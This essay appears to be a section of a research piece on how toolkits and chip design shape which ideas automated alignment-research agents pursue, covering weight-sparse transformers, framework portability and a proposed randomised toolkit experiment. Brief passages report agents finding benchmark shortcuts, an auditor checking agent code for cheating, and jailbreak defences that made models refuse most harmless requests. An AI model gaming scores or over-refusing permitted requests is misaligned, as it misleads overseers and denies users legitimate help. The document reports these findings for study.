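The trial-count model compares a weaker idea that has good tools with a better idea that has none, and it shows how much agent-written code could help. Suppose agents write all the software for both ideas without using any of the budget, and everything else stays the same. The budget in the table is still 200 hours.

| | Set-up cost | Run cost | Trials | Chance of at least one success |
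|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker idea, existing tools | 10 hours | 2 hours | 95 | about 62% |
| Weaker idea, free code | 0 | 2 hours | 100 | about 63% |
| Better idea, no tools | 140 hours | 10 hours | 6 | about 17% |
| Better idea, free code | 0 | 10 hours | 20 | about 46% |
| Better idea, free code and cheaper runs | 0 | 6 hours | 33 | about 63% |
| Better idea, free code and equally cheap runs | 0 | 2 hours | 100 | about 95% |

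Free code raises the better idea's chance of winning from 17 to 46 per cent, but it still trails the weaker idea because each of its runs takes five times as long. It matches the weaker idea only when its runs take about six hours, and reaches 95 per cent only when they are as short as the weaker idea's.

A simple rule follows. With no set-up cost, the expected number of successes is

p × H / c

where p is the chance of success per trial, H the budget and c the run cost. The budget is the same for both ideas, so the one with the higher p/c has the better chance. For the weaker idea, p/c is 0.01/2, or 0.005. For the better one it is 0.03/10, or 0.003. An idea that is three times as likely to work on each trial can afford runs that cost about three times as much, and no more.

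The model assumes that run cost is fixed, but agents can sometimes lower that too. Anthropic has asked successive AI models to speed up a program that trains a language model, and the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Speed-ups this large would make many ideas practical that researchers have dismissed as too slow. But a program can become 52 times faster on the same machine only if it started at least 52 times slower than the machine allowed. So how much an agent can reduce the run cost of a neglected idea depends on whether the code or the chip makes it slow.

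### When the code is to blame

Capsule networks, introduced in 2017, are Hooker's example of an idea that specialised chips run badly. Their units work in small groups called capsules. Each capsule outputs a vector of numbers describing properties of one part of an image, such as its position and angle, while an ordinary unit outputs only the strength of a match. A "squashing" function scales the vector so that its length lies between 0 and 1, and the network treats that length as the probability that the part is present.

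In the next step, called routing by agreement, each capsule predicts what the larger objects it might belong to should look like. Over several rounds, the network sends more of a capsule's output to the objects for which other capsules make similar predictions. For example, if the capsules for a nose and a mouth predict the same face at the same angle, the network sends more of their output to that face. The inventors hoped this would fix convolutional networks' poor handling of rotated objects and of how parts make up a whole.

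Hooker takes the example from a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, *Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut*. She writes that the networks' performance "falls off a cliff" on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Barham and Isard blame much of this on software. Programs for these chips rely on a limited set of large, hand-tuned kernels. If no kernel matches a researcher's operation, the researcher has to build it from several kernels, and the chip wastes time rearranging data between them.

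If they are right, this was partly a software lottery of the kind that agents could end, because an agent could now write the missing kernel. Capsule networks might then run many times faster and still lose to newer designs, but the comparison would be fair.

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), which Hooker co-wrote, has the clearest measurements of this problem. A framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow lets a researcher write a model once and, in principle, run it on different chips. The team sampled 63 to 65 functions from each of three frameworks, including about 20 of the most used, and ran the frameworks' own tests for them on a GPU and a TPU.

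| Framework | Functions that failed some or all tests on the GPU | On the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

On the TPU, 46 per cent of PyTorch's most used functions failed at least partly, slightly more than in the whole sample. Failure rates were almost identical on an older and a newer generation of GPU.

Functions that did run were often much slower. Moving from GPU to TPU made 81.4 per cent of the PyTorch functions more than ten times slower. The worst, a sorting function, took 0.157 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, roughly 6,000 times as long. Such small tests probably exaggerate the effect on real work, because a long training run spreads fixed delays over many more operations.

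Most of this looks like a software problem. JAX ran almost everywhere because its developers had designed it to work with TPUs, and 97 per cent of its functions ran on the same TPU where many PyTorch functions failed. An agent can write a missing function itself, which adds only a modest amount of set-up work. The tests used framework versions from 2022 and 2023, so some of the gaps have probably closed. But 91.8 per cent of the JAX functions were faster on the TPU than on the GPU, so even software that runs on both chips is much better suited to one of them.

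### Weight-sparse transformers

The best alignment example of an idea held back by chips is the weight-sparse transformer. Sparse autoencoders try to untangle a model after it has been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models that were less tangled to begin with, by forcing most of the parameters, or weights, to be zero. Each unit in such a model connects to only a few others, compared with thousands in an ordinary model, so the model has less room to spread one concept over many units.

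After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each grid and sets the rest to zero. It starts with every weight in use and gradually keeps fewer during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

The team trained its models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activation. The circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

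The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections, which is small enough to describe in full. In the first layer, one unit detects the opening quotation mark and another detects which kind it is. Later, an attention head (a part of the model that moves information between words) uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The model then writes the matching mark.

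Another circuit let the researchers predict a failure. To choose between one closing bracket and two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. A long list dilutes the average, so the team expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Long nested lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. Alignment researchers would like to predict the failures of real systems in this way, though predicting a mismatched bracket is much simpler than predicting deception.

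These benefits require far more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much for training and use as ordinary models of comparable ability. In the trial-count model, a run that needed 100 times as much computation as the tooled idea would take 200 hours. The whole budget would cover one trial, and the better idea's chance of success would be 3 per cent even if agents wrote all the code for free.

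The estimate applies to the team's method at the time, which they expect others to improve, so it matters how much of the estimate is due to the chip. A GPU does most of its arithmetic on tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers. When only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the chip still fetches and multiplies all the zeros in a block. A program can pick out just the nonzero weights, but then it has to use the GPU's general-purpose cores. On an H100, the tensor cores manage about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip manages about 60 trillion.

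Going by those peak speeds, skipping the zeros should be faster once fewer than about 6 per cent of the weights are in use. The team found that it was faster only below 1 per cent, presumably because fetching scattered numbers is slow. If the speedup grows in proportion as that share falls, a model that uses 0.1 per cent of its weights would run the multiplication about ten times faster than with the standard code, a substantial benefit for someone using a finished model.

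Training gains less from a better kernel. Each grid of weights needs three multiplications of roughly equal size in a training step. One produces the output, another passes the error back to earlier layers, and the third works out how each weight should change. The first two use the sparse grid of weights, so a better kernel can skip most of their work. The third multiplies two dense grids, and its results help decide which weights to keep, so the program can't skip any of them in advance. Even if the first two took no time, training would be at most three times faster.

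Agents could do some of this engineering. Gao and colleagues tried some faster designs early on, but decided that rebuilding their code around them would slow down their experiments. Engineering time was scarce, and agents that write code would make such a rebuild much easier. Gao and colleagues also think the remaining training problems are solvable, for instance by estimating which weights to keep or updating the choice less often. But they argue that sparse models can't catch up with dense ones on any chip. A chip for scattered weights needs extra wiring to send each number to its own arithmetic circuit, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip uses for more arithmetic circuits.

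The claim that hardware is holding back a superior idea is therefore only partly right. Today's GPUs make weight-sparse models slower than they need to be, but some of the extra cost comes from sparsity itself. Someone who wants the most capable model for the money has good reason to prefer a dense one. An alignment researcher might reasonably pay more for a model that people can understand, but probably not 100 times more for a sizable model.

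### A year of progress on sparsity

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that weight-sparse training still needed substantially more computation than ordinary training, and that it was still difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights but set at most 90 per cent of them to zero. This left at least about 42 million weights in use, making the networks far denser than OpenAI's sparsest.

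The best evidence on what kernels can do comes from a related kind of sparsity. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) at Sakana AI and Nvidia kept all the weights but trained models so that more than 99 per cent of the activations in their feed-forward layers were zero. These layers account for over 80 per cent of the computation in large models. The official GPU kernels for sparse calculations often run slower than the dense ones, so the team wrote its own, which store only the non-zero values and their positions, packed in small tiles that match the way a GPU already divides its work.

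Training and use became up to about 20 per cent faster, but a rough count of operations suggests that a much larger speedup was possible. The program still has to do about a third of the feed-forward work to find out which units are active, but it can skip nearly all of the rest. That would cut the total work by roughly half and double the speed. Experts working with the chip's maker got only a small part of that gain, so agents that write similar kernels shouldn't be expected to get the full speedup.

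Some studies of sparse training are much more positive. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse models can match the accuracy of dense ones with about 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's estimate, because the study chose a level of sparsity for efficiency, while OpenAI made its models much sparser so that they would be readable. Operation counts also usually leave out multiplications by zero, which a GPU may perform anyway.

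Other researchers try to avoid the heavy compute that sparse training needs. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two options: finding more efficient training methods, or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began on the second by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translators between their layers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model also switched marks. They suggest doing this for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, because covering everything a leading model does would take too much compute.

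*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a finished model further so that its attention becomes sparse. On two tasks with GPT-2, the most important attention heads in the new version overlapped by about 40 to 50 per cent with those in the original. The paper describes this difference as expected, since the aim is to reorganise the model into something simpler. But someone studying how the original model works can't assume that the simpler version works the same way.

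The most useful case for judging cheap code is a replication in the blog post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The researcher rewrote the training code and added several missing parts, including the program that finds circuits and a viewer for them. The new code trained models about three times faster in their tests, a substantial gain for a single project but far short of a factor of 100.

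The replication also showed how a working tool can mislead. Weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked sensible. The researcher then gave the circuit finder a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The finder still produced a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. The tool had partly built a solution by choosing which parts to remove, rather than only finding one already in the model.

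In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" in sentences with two names. The researcher ran the circuit finder 100 times on sentences where the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by looking at either name. On sentences where both names had the same gender, the full model still did well, but many of the circuits failed completely. They used a shortcut that the full model didn't rely on. The post concludes that repeatedly improving a score that rewards small circuits and good predictions is likely to produce appealing but wrong explanations. It attributes the problem to the circuit finder and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is a good idea.

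An agent could have written that circuit finder in a few hours, and it would have looked like a success by its own score. Finding the flaw took a researcher who distrusted a good result and thought of a nonsense task to test the method on, and free code doesn't remove the need for that work.

OpenAI released its sparse models for anyone to download, and others have built on them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used one of them, along with other small models, to test whether people can explain single weights. Reusing these models avoids the expense of training new ones, but as with the ready-made sparse autoencoders for Gemma, researchers and agents will mostly study the few that someone else has paid to train.

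### What a new chip costs

In 2020, Hooker predicted that the next few generations of chips or specialised kernels would correct hardware's bias against sparsity, because companies wanted smaller models and there was wide agreement that sparsity would help. Nvidia's GPUs now support one regular pattern, in which at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. This can at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues usually got less. GPUs still handle scattered zeros, the kind their method produces, badly. Sparsity has had to wait this long despite its commercial appeal, so ideas that matter only to alignment researchers will probably wait longer for hardware support.

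The cost of chips explains much of the delay. Hooker cited a 2019 estimate that a new generation of chip takes $30 to $80 million and two to three years to develop. Estimates for the most advanced manufacturing processes now run to several hundred million dollars, though chips on older processes cost far less. Even $30 million would pay for more than 1,600 repeats of Wen and colleagues' $18,000 experiment with nine agents. Hardware also has to stay useful for more than about three years to be worth making, so chip makers bet on methods they expect to last.

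A chip built for one purpose can be worth the money. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, gives the example of Anton, a 2008 machine for scientific simulation that was about 500 times faster than ordinary hardware of its time. A speedup that large would change the prospects of almost any neglected idea. But he notes that chips take years to develop, while AI models change every few months or even weeks, so a chip designed around today's model may be out of date when it arrives. He wants hardware that people can reprogram after it is made.

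Agents might eventually make chip design cheap too, which would start to lower the run cost in the trial-count model. Hooker mentioned experiments that used reinforcement learning to arrange the components on a chip. Google has since used the method for its TPUs, although outside researchers have disputed how much better it is than existing tools. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit that multiplies matrices, and Google adopted the change for a later TPU. On Computer Architecture Today, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg suggest having AI search for new chip designs and algorithms together.

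The results so far have sped up particular steps in designing chips that companies already wanted. Even if design were free, companies would still have to pay for manufacturing and testing, a mistake found in the finished chip could mean repeating both, and the chip would need enough buyers to cover these costs. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe the resulting deadlock, in which nobody uses a different kind of hardware because no software supports it, and nobody writes software for it because nobody uses it. Agents could supply the missing software by writing compilers and libraries before a chip has any users.

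They could also make better use of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can rearrange after buying them. Hooker described programming these as "very painful and time consuming" even for simple algorithms, and agents are good at removing that kind of difficulty. An FPGA is much slower than a GPU at dense arithmetic, so few people would train a large model on one. But for an idea that GPUs run very badly, an FPGA would let a researcher test a different circuit without paying to have a new chip made.

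## How to test whether a toolkit steers agents, and how to correct it

Free code and reprogrammable chips would give agents more ideas to choose from, but agents might still pick whatever their toolkit makes easiest. Researchers can test this by running the same agent many times and changing only the resources it has. The two Anthropic studies of automated alignment researchers included some changes of this kind, mostly to find out what raises scores.

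### What the two studies changed

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, repeated its sycophancy run with parts of the harness missing and compared the best score each version reached within 150 scored methods.

| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| No shared forum | 17.1% |
| No internet, but a survey of the literature written in advance | 29.4% |
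| No internet and no survey | 20.7% |

Agents that could not read one another's results on the forum scored about six points lower. But agents that had the survey but no internet access beat the agents with full access by six points, and it's hard to see why removing web search would help. If chance produced that gap, it could have produced the others. The team ran each version only once and calls the ordering suggestive.

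In the April study, Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow in which agents proposed ideas, planned, wrote code, ran a quick test, trained in full, analysed the results and started again. Agents did better without it. The team's explanation is that fixed steps rush every idea into a full training run, whereas an agent left alone first tests the assumption behind the idea with an experiment that takes little compute.

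The team also tried three ways for agents to share findings. Agents did best when each had a local copy of all the findings to browse, which also let them come across findings they would not have known to look for. They did worse when they searched a remote database by keyword. They also did worse with a search service that accepted more complex requests, because in practice they sent it keywords too. These comparisons come from development logs. The team saw the same patterns in many runs but did not validate them at full scale.

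All these comparisons changed how agents planned, read or shared, but not which libraries, benchmarks or target models they used. They also measured outcomes with a score, which can hide a change in research direction.

Two other experiments in the August study come closer. When the team restricted the training methods that agents could use on sycophancy, the agents' choices changed. In the unrestricted run, 74 per cent of the methods used steering, typically to create a less sycophantic teacher for the model to learn from. The restricted runs banned steering, so agents had to use other methods. This shows that agents adapt to rules, but not how strongly convenience affects them, because a library makes one method easier without ruling out the others.

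The other experiment isolated the effect of the benchmark by giving three groups of agents different jailbreak benchmarks. But the team compared scores and did not report whether the groups had used different kinds of methods.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes such systems as sets of separate components, including the agents, their tools, their permissions, their starting instructions and the evaluator. Changing one component at a time shows which one caused a gain. Akhbari compared ten recent systems, including the April one, by marking the components that each system's designers had deliberately chosen and built their argument around. The comparison leaves out the tools and the outside environment, as background that every system has "but none sets". It covers only ten systems and relies on the designers' own descriptions, but these designers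 seem to have treated tools much as Hooker thinks machine-learning researchers treated hardware, as a fixed fact about the world.

### A proposal for a randomised test

A direct test would be to assign toolkits to agents at random and record what the agents do. The following design is a proposal, and the numbers in its examples are invented.

1. Choose a question that several kinds of method could answer, such as how to make language models less sycophantic. Give every team of agents the same instructions, time and computing power.
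2. Prepare toolkits that differ in one component. To test libraries, toolkit A could contain well-documented code for preference optimisation, and toolkit B equally good code for steering. Every team may still install or write anything else.
3. Assign toolkits to whole teams, because agents that share a forum copy one another. Teams must not see other teams' results.
4. Agree on a list of method families in advance. Ask judges who don't know which toolkit a team had to sort its first proposal and its final method into these families.
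5. Score every final method on the same held-out evaluation, which is in none of the toolkits.

The influence of the toolkit on the method is then the mutual information between them:

I(T;M) = H(M) − H(M|T)

Here T is the toolkit and M is the method family. H(M) is the entropy of the methods across all teams, which Wen and colleagues used to measure the spread of ideas. H(M|T) is the average entropy among teams with the same toolkit. The difference, H(M) − H(M|T), is how much knowing a team's toolkit reduces uncertainty about its method.

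Suppose that half the teams get each toolkit, and that all of them choose either preference optimisation or steering.

| Teams with A that choose preference optimisation | Teams with B that choose it | Entropy within a toolkit (bits) | I(T;M) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |

The two methods are equally common overall in every row, so H(M) is 1 bit. The result is 1 bit if the toolkit fully determines the method and 0 if it makes no difference, and it falls quickly as the toolkit's influence weakens. In the 80 per cent row, the toolkit changes the choice of six teams in ten, but the result is only 0.28 bits, so researchers should publish the percentages as well.

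A result of 0 can also mean that every team chose preference optimisation whatever its toolkit. H(M) would then be 0 too, and the agents would have converged for a reason other than their toolkits, such as habits learned from their training data.

Small experiments tend to overstate a toolkit's effect because small groups differ by chance. With eight equally popular method families and a toolkit that has no effect, the formula still gives about 0.3 bits on average for 20 teams and about 0.03 bits for 200. To allow for this, researchers can shuffle the toolkit labels among the teams thousands of times, recalculate the measure each time, and see how often a shuffled result is at least as high as the real one.

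A laboratory could afford this experiment. At the August study's rate of about $4 an hour for each agent, a team of five running for 48 hours costs about $960 in model fees. Forty teams would cost about $38,000, plus computing. A cheaper version would stop after the first proposal, before any scores arrive, and measure only the toolkit's initial influence. Comparing first proposals with final methods would show whether scores later lead agents to abandon the convenient choice, as they did when the August agents switched training methods halfway through a run.

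The same runs can test several components at once. Two sets of libraries, two sets of benchmarks and two target models combine into eight toolkits. With 80 teams, ten would get each toolkit, but 40 would get each set of libraries, each set of benchmarks and each model. Using every team in all three comparisons saves money. The measure would also show whether one component matters much more than the others.

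In a more ambitious version, researchers could ask agents to find and fix the most serious safety problem in a model, give different teams benchmarks for different failures, and let M be the failure each team works on. This is closer to what worries alignment researchers, since a poor choice of problem is harder to notice than a poor choice of method. But the agents' choices would be harder to judge, because no held-out score can rank the problems.

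I(T;M) measures whether toolkits change which methods teams use. Researchers need the held-out evaluation to tell whether that change does any harm. If teams with toolkit A use different methods from teams with toolkit B but produce equally safe models, the toolkits' influence is real but may not matter.

### Widening what agents can score and run

Agents improve what they can score, so the most direct remedy is to write evaluations for neglected failures, though this also takes the most human judgement. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise against without overfitting.

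The August study suggests some untested ways to speed this up. Besides the forecaster of new failures and the tool that builds tests from transcripts, it proposes better statistical estimates of very rare failures, so that agents can reduce a risk they almost never observe. The forecaster's weakness is that it would learn only from failures that people noticed in past generations of models. If people missed a kind of failure in every generation, the forecaster would learn to miss it too.

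A new evaluation also needs a check for models that refuse harmless requests, as in the week-long run on GLM-4. On StrongREJECT, one of the jailbreak benchmarks, methods that the team rejected for failing this check closed 95.2 per cent of the gap, while methods that passed closed 43.1 per cent. Across the jailbreak runs, the worst rejected model complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests, well below the required minimum of 58 per cent.

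Using several target models helps with a different problem, which is that some methods work only on the model where agents found them. The evidence for this remedy is fairly good, since one of the April methods worked on chat and maths but failed on code. Wen and colleagues recommend that agents search with several datasets and that people then test the results on entirely new ones. Harder questions from the same source are not enough, because some of the shortcuts agents found in maths and code also worked on the harder questions.

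Testing the winners on a larger model, as the August team did, can't identify ideas that failed only because the first model was too small. Researchers would have to retest some of the failures to find those. Suppose they pick ten rejected ideas at random and spend 50 chip-hours on each, about what an attempt on a 32-billion-parameter model took in the August study. The same 500 chip-hours would cover about 1,000 half-hour runs on a small model. That is a lot of compute for ten ideas, but retesting failures is the only way to learn how often ideas that fail on small models work on larger ones.

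Deeper access, such as to activations or checkpoints, costs developers little money but carries security and legal risks. It is needed to answer some questions, such as when a behaviour first appeared in training. The evidence that it would redirect agents is weak, since the AuditBench agents got little help from tools that read activations. A developer could include deeper access in the randomised test by giving it to only some teams.

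Portable tools for neglected methods have the best causal evidence, although it comes from biology. When the NIH agreements made engineered mice easier to obtain, new researchers used the mice for new purposes. Agents have also made portable tools easier to write. But a tool has to reach agents in a form they will use, as AuditBench showed. The April comparison of ways to share findings suggests that people could easily help by putting documentation and working examples for neglected methods directly into the sandbox, where agents will find them without searching.

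In her 2020 essay, Hooker argued that the way to avoid hardware lotteries is to make it cheaper and quicker to explore different combinations of hardware, software and algorithms. Because new chips take years to develop, she wanted better feedback in the meantime about how algorithms interact with existing ones. She suggested easy ways to test an algorithm on several chips, tools that show where a program loses time, and perhaps software that recommends suitable hardware. She also favoured specialised programming languages, which give up some flexibility so that programs can run on more kinds of chip.

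Her feedback proposal suits agents well. An agent that can see that the chip spent most of its time moving data can attribute a poor score to the implementation, where it might otherwise drop the idea. Wen and colleagues make a similar point about training. If an idea fails because the updates to the model grew out of control, a search based only on the score may abandon the whole direction, but an agent that reads the logs can change a setting and try again.

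No direct evidence supports reserving compute for slow experiments, but the trial-count model gives a reason to do it. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 hours for the two ideas in that model. If it uses all of them on the weaker idea, which has good tools, it gets 495 trials and a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one success. If it reserves 400 hours for the better idea, which has no tools, the weaker idea's chance falls only to 94.8 per cent and the better idea gets a 55 per cent chance. Whoever runs the agents has to set this reserve, because an agent trying to get the best score in its own 200 hours should still choose the weaker idea.

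The August study proposes ways to spend less time on slow experiments, such as predicting results in advance, stopping unpromising runs early, and finding quick measurements that predict slow ones. These could help a great deal with failures that take days to appear. They could also bring the bias back, since a quick measurement will be most reliable for the kinds of experiment researchers have already run many times.

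### Keeping the search broad

Another approach is to keep the same toolkit but change how agents choose their next idea. Wen and colleagues did this by giving each agent a different, vague starting direction. In the August study, starting with five human ideas instead of one did not help, and teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, though all the differences were within the margin of error. This is possibly because the August agents could drop their starting idea after a fair try, and soon settled on the same family of methods. The two studies also used different problems, so this is a guess.

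Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, put a manager in charge of the choice. Their system, the Agentic Idea Manager, works in rounds:

1. A language model sorts all the ideas proposed so far into clusters, then ranks the clusters and the ideas within them by promise.
2. It tells each of several parallel coding agents whether to exploit a promising cluster or explore a neglected one, and whether to pick a high-ranked idea or an uncertain one within it.
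3. The coding agents implement their ideas and score the results.
4. An auditor checks for cheating and for code that does something other than the idea described. If the code tested a different idea, the auditor corrects the record, so that the score counts for the idea that actually ran.
5. The system uses the results to propose new ideas, and a planner decides how many agents to run in the next round.

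In one task, agents had to choose training data that would make a model better at following instructions. By the third round the system had 33 ideas in four clusters. Two agents worked on the top cluster. One tested a refinement of the best idea so far and scored 0.119. The other tested an idea the system had ranked fifth of six and matched the best score to date, 0.377.

Choi and colleagues tested the system on ten engineering tasks, including faster sorting, encryption and GPU programs, with three runs per task. It averaged 67.0 per cent on five tasks, compared with 65.4 for the strongest rival, and 55.8 against 50.9 on the other five. The team tested the effect of removing parts of the system on only one task, where removing the clustering and ranking lowered the score most, from 90.5 to 85.9. None of the tasks was about alignment, and all had automatic scores.

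The paper also has a useful calculation of when breadth pays. Suppose there are K distinct research directions, G of them good, and a search tries C different ones. If nobody can tell in advance which are good, the chance of trying at least one good direction is

P = 1 − (K − G choose C) / (K choose C)

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things from n. With 100 directions, five of them good, nine agents that all work on the same direction have a 5 per cent chance. Nine agents on nine directions have a 38 per cent chance, and it takes 37 directions to reach 90 per cent. If 50 of the 100 are good, two directions already give about 75 per cent, so there is much less to gain from a wide search.

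The calculation overstates the value of breadth because it counts a good direction as found as soon as someone tries it. Ideas often need many attempts, and agents that try every direction once may dismiss the good ones. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this tension, and their system gives each idea several attempts. The calculation also assumes that a popular direction is no more likely to be good than an obscure one. If published work is a reasonable guide to which directions are good, a search that starts with familiar methods will do better than the calculation predicts.

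Even a very broad search covers only the ideas that its language model generates, for problems that somebody has made scorable. The system could therefore spread agents across the methods for reducing sycophancy while keeping them all on that one problem.

### When to leave agents alone

Concentrating on one approach often helps. In the final comparison on the data-selection task, Choi and colleagues' system scored 61.8, while the rival AdaEvolve, which mainly keeps improving its best program, scored 82.7. Choi and colleagues suspect that careful tuning of one recipe helped more on this task than new strategies did. Forcing agents to try many different approaches on a problem like this would waste most of their compute. When a team shares one method, it also has more people and agents to find bugs in that method, and it can compare results more easily.

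In the August study, teams that explored more widely did not score higher. On average, runs reached about 80 per cent of their final score in the first quarter, and the study concludes that the exploratory phase produced most of the improvement. That may be true, but early gains are usually the easiest to find, and the spread of methods narrowed only slightly over the run. The data don't show whether a wider search would have scored higher or lower.

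The strongest reason to leave agents alone is that they can correct themselves when the score is a good guide. An agent that starts with a familiar method and switches to a better one as results come in loses only a little time. Intervening makes more sense when the score is a poor guide, or when agents never try the better method. The randomised test could help distinguish these cases. If teams with different toolkits chose different methods and did equally well on the shared evaluation, a laboratory would have little reason to pay for new tools, at least for the failures that the evaluation covers.
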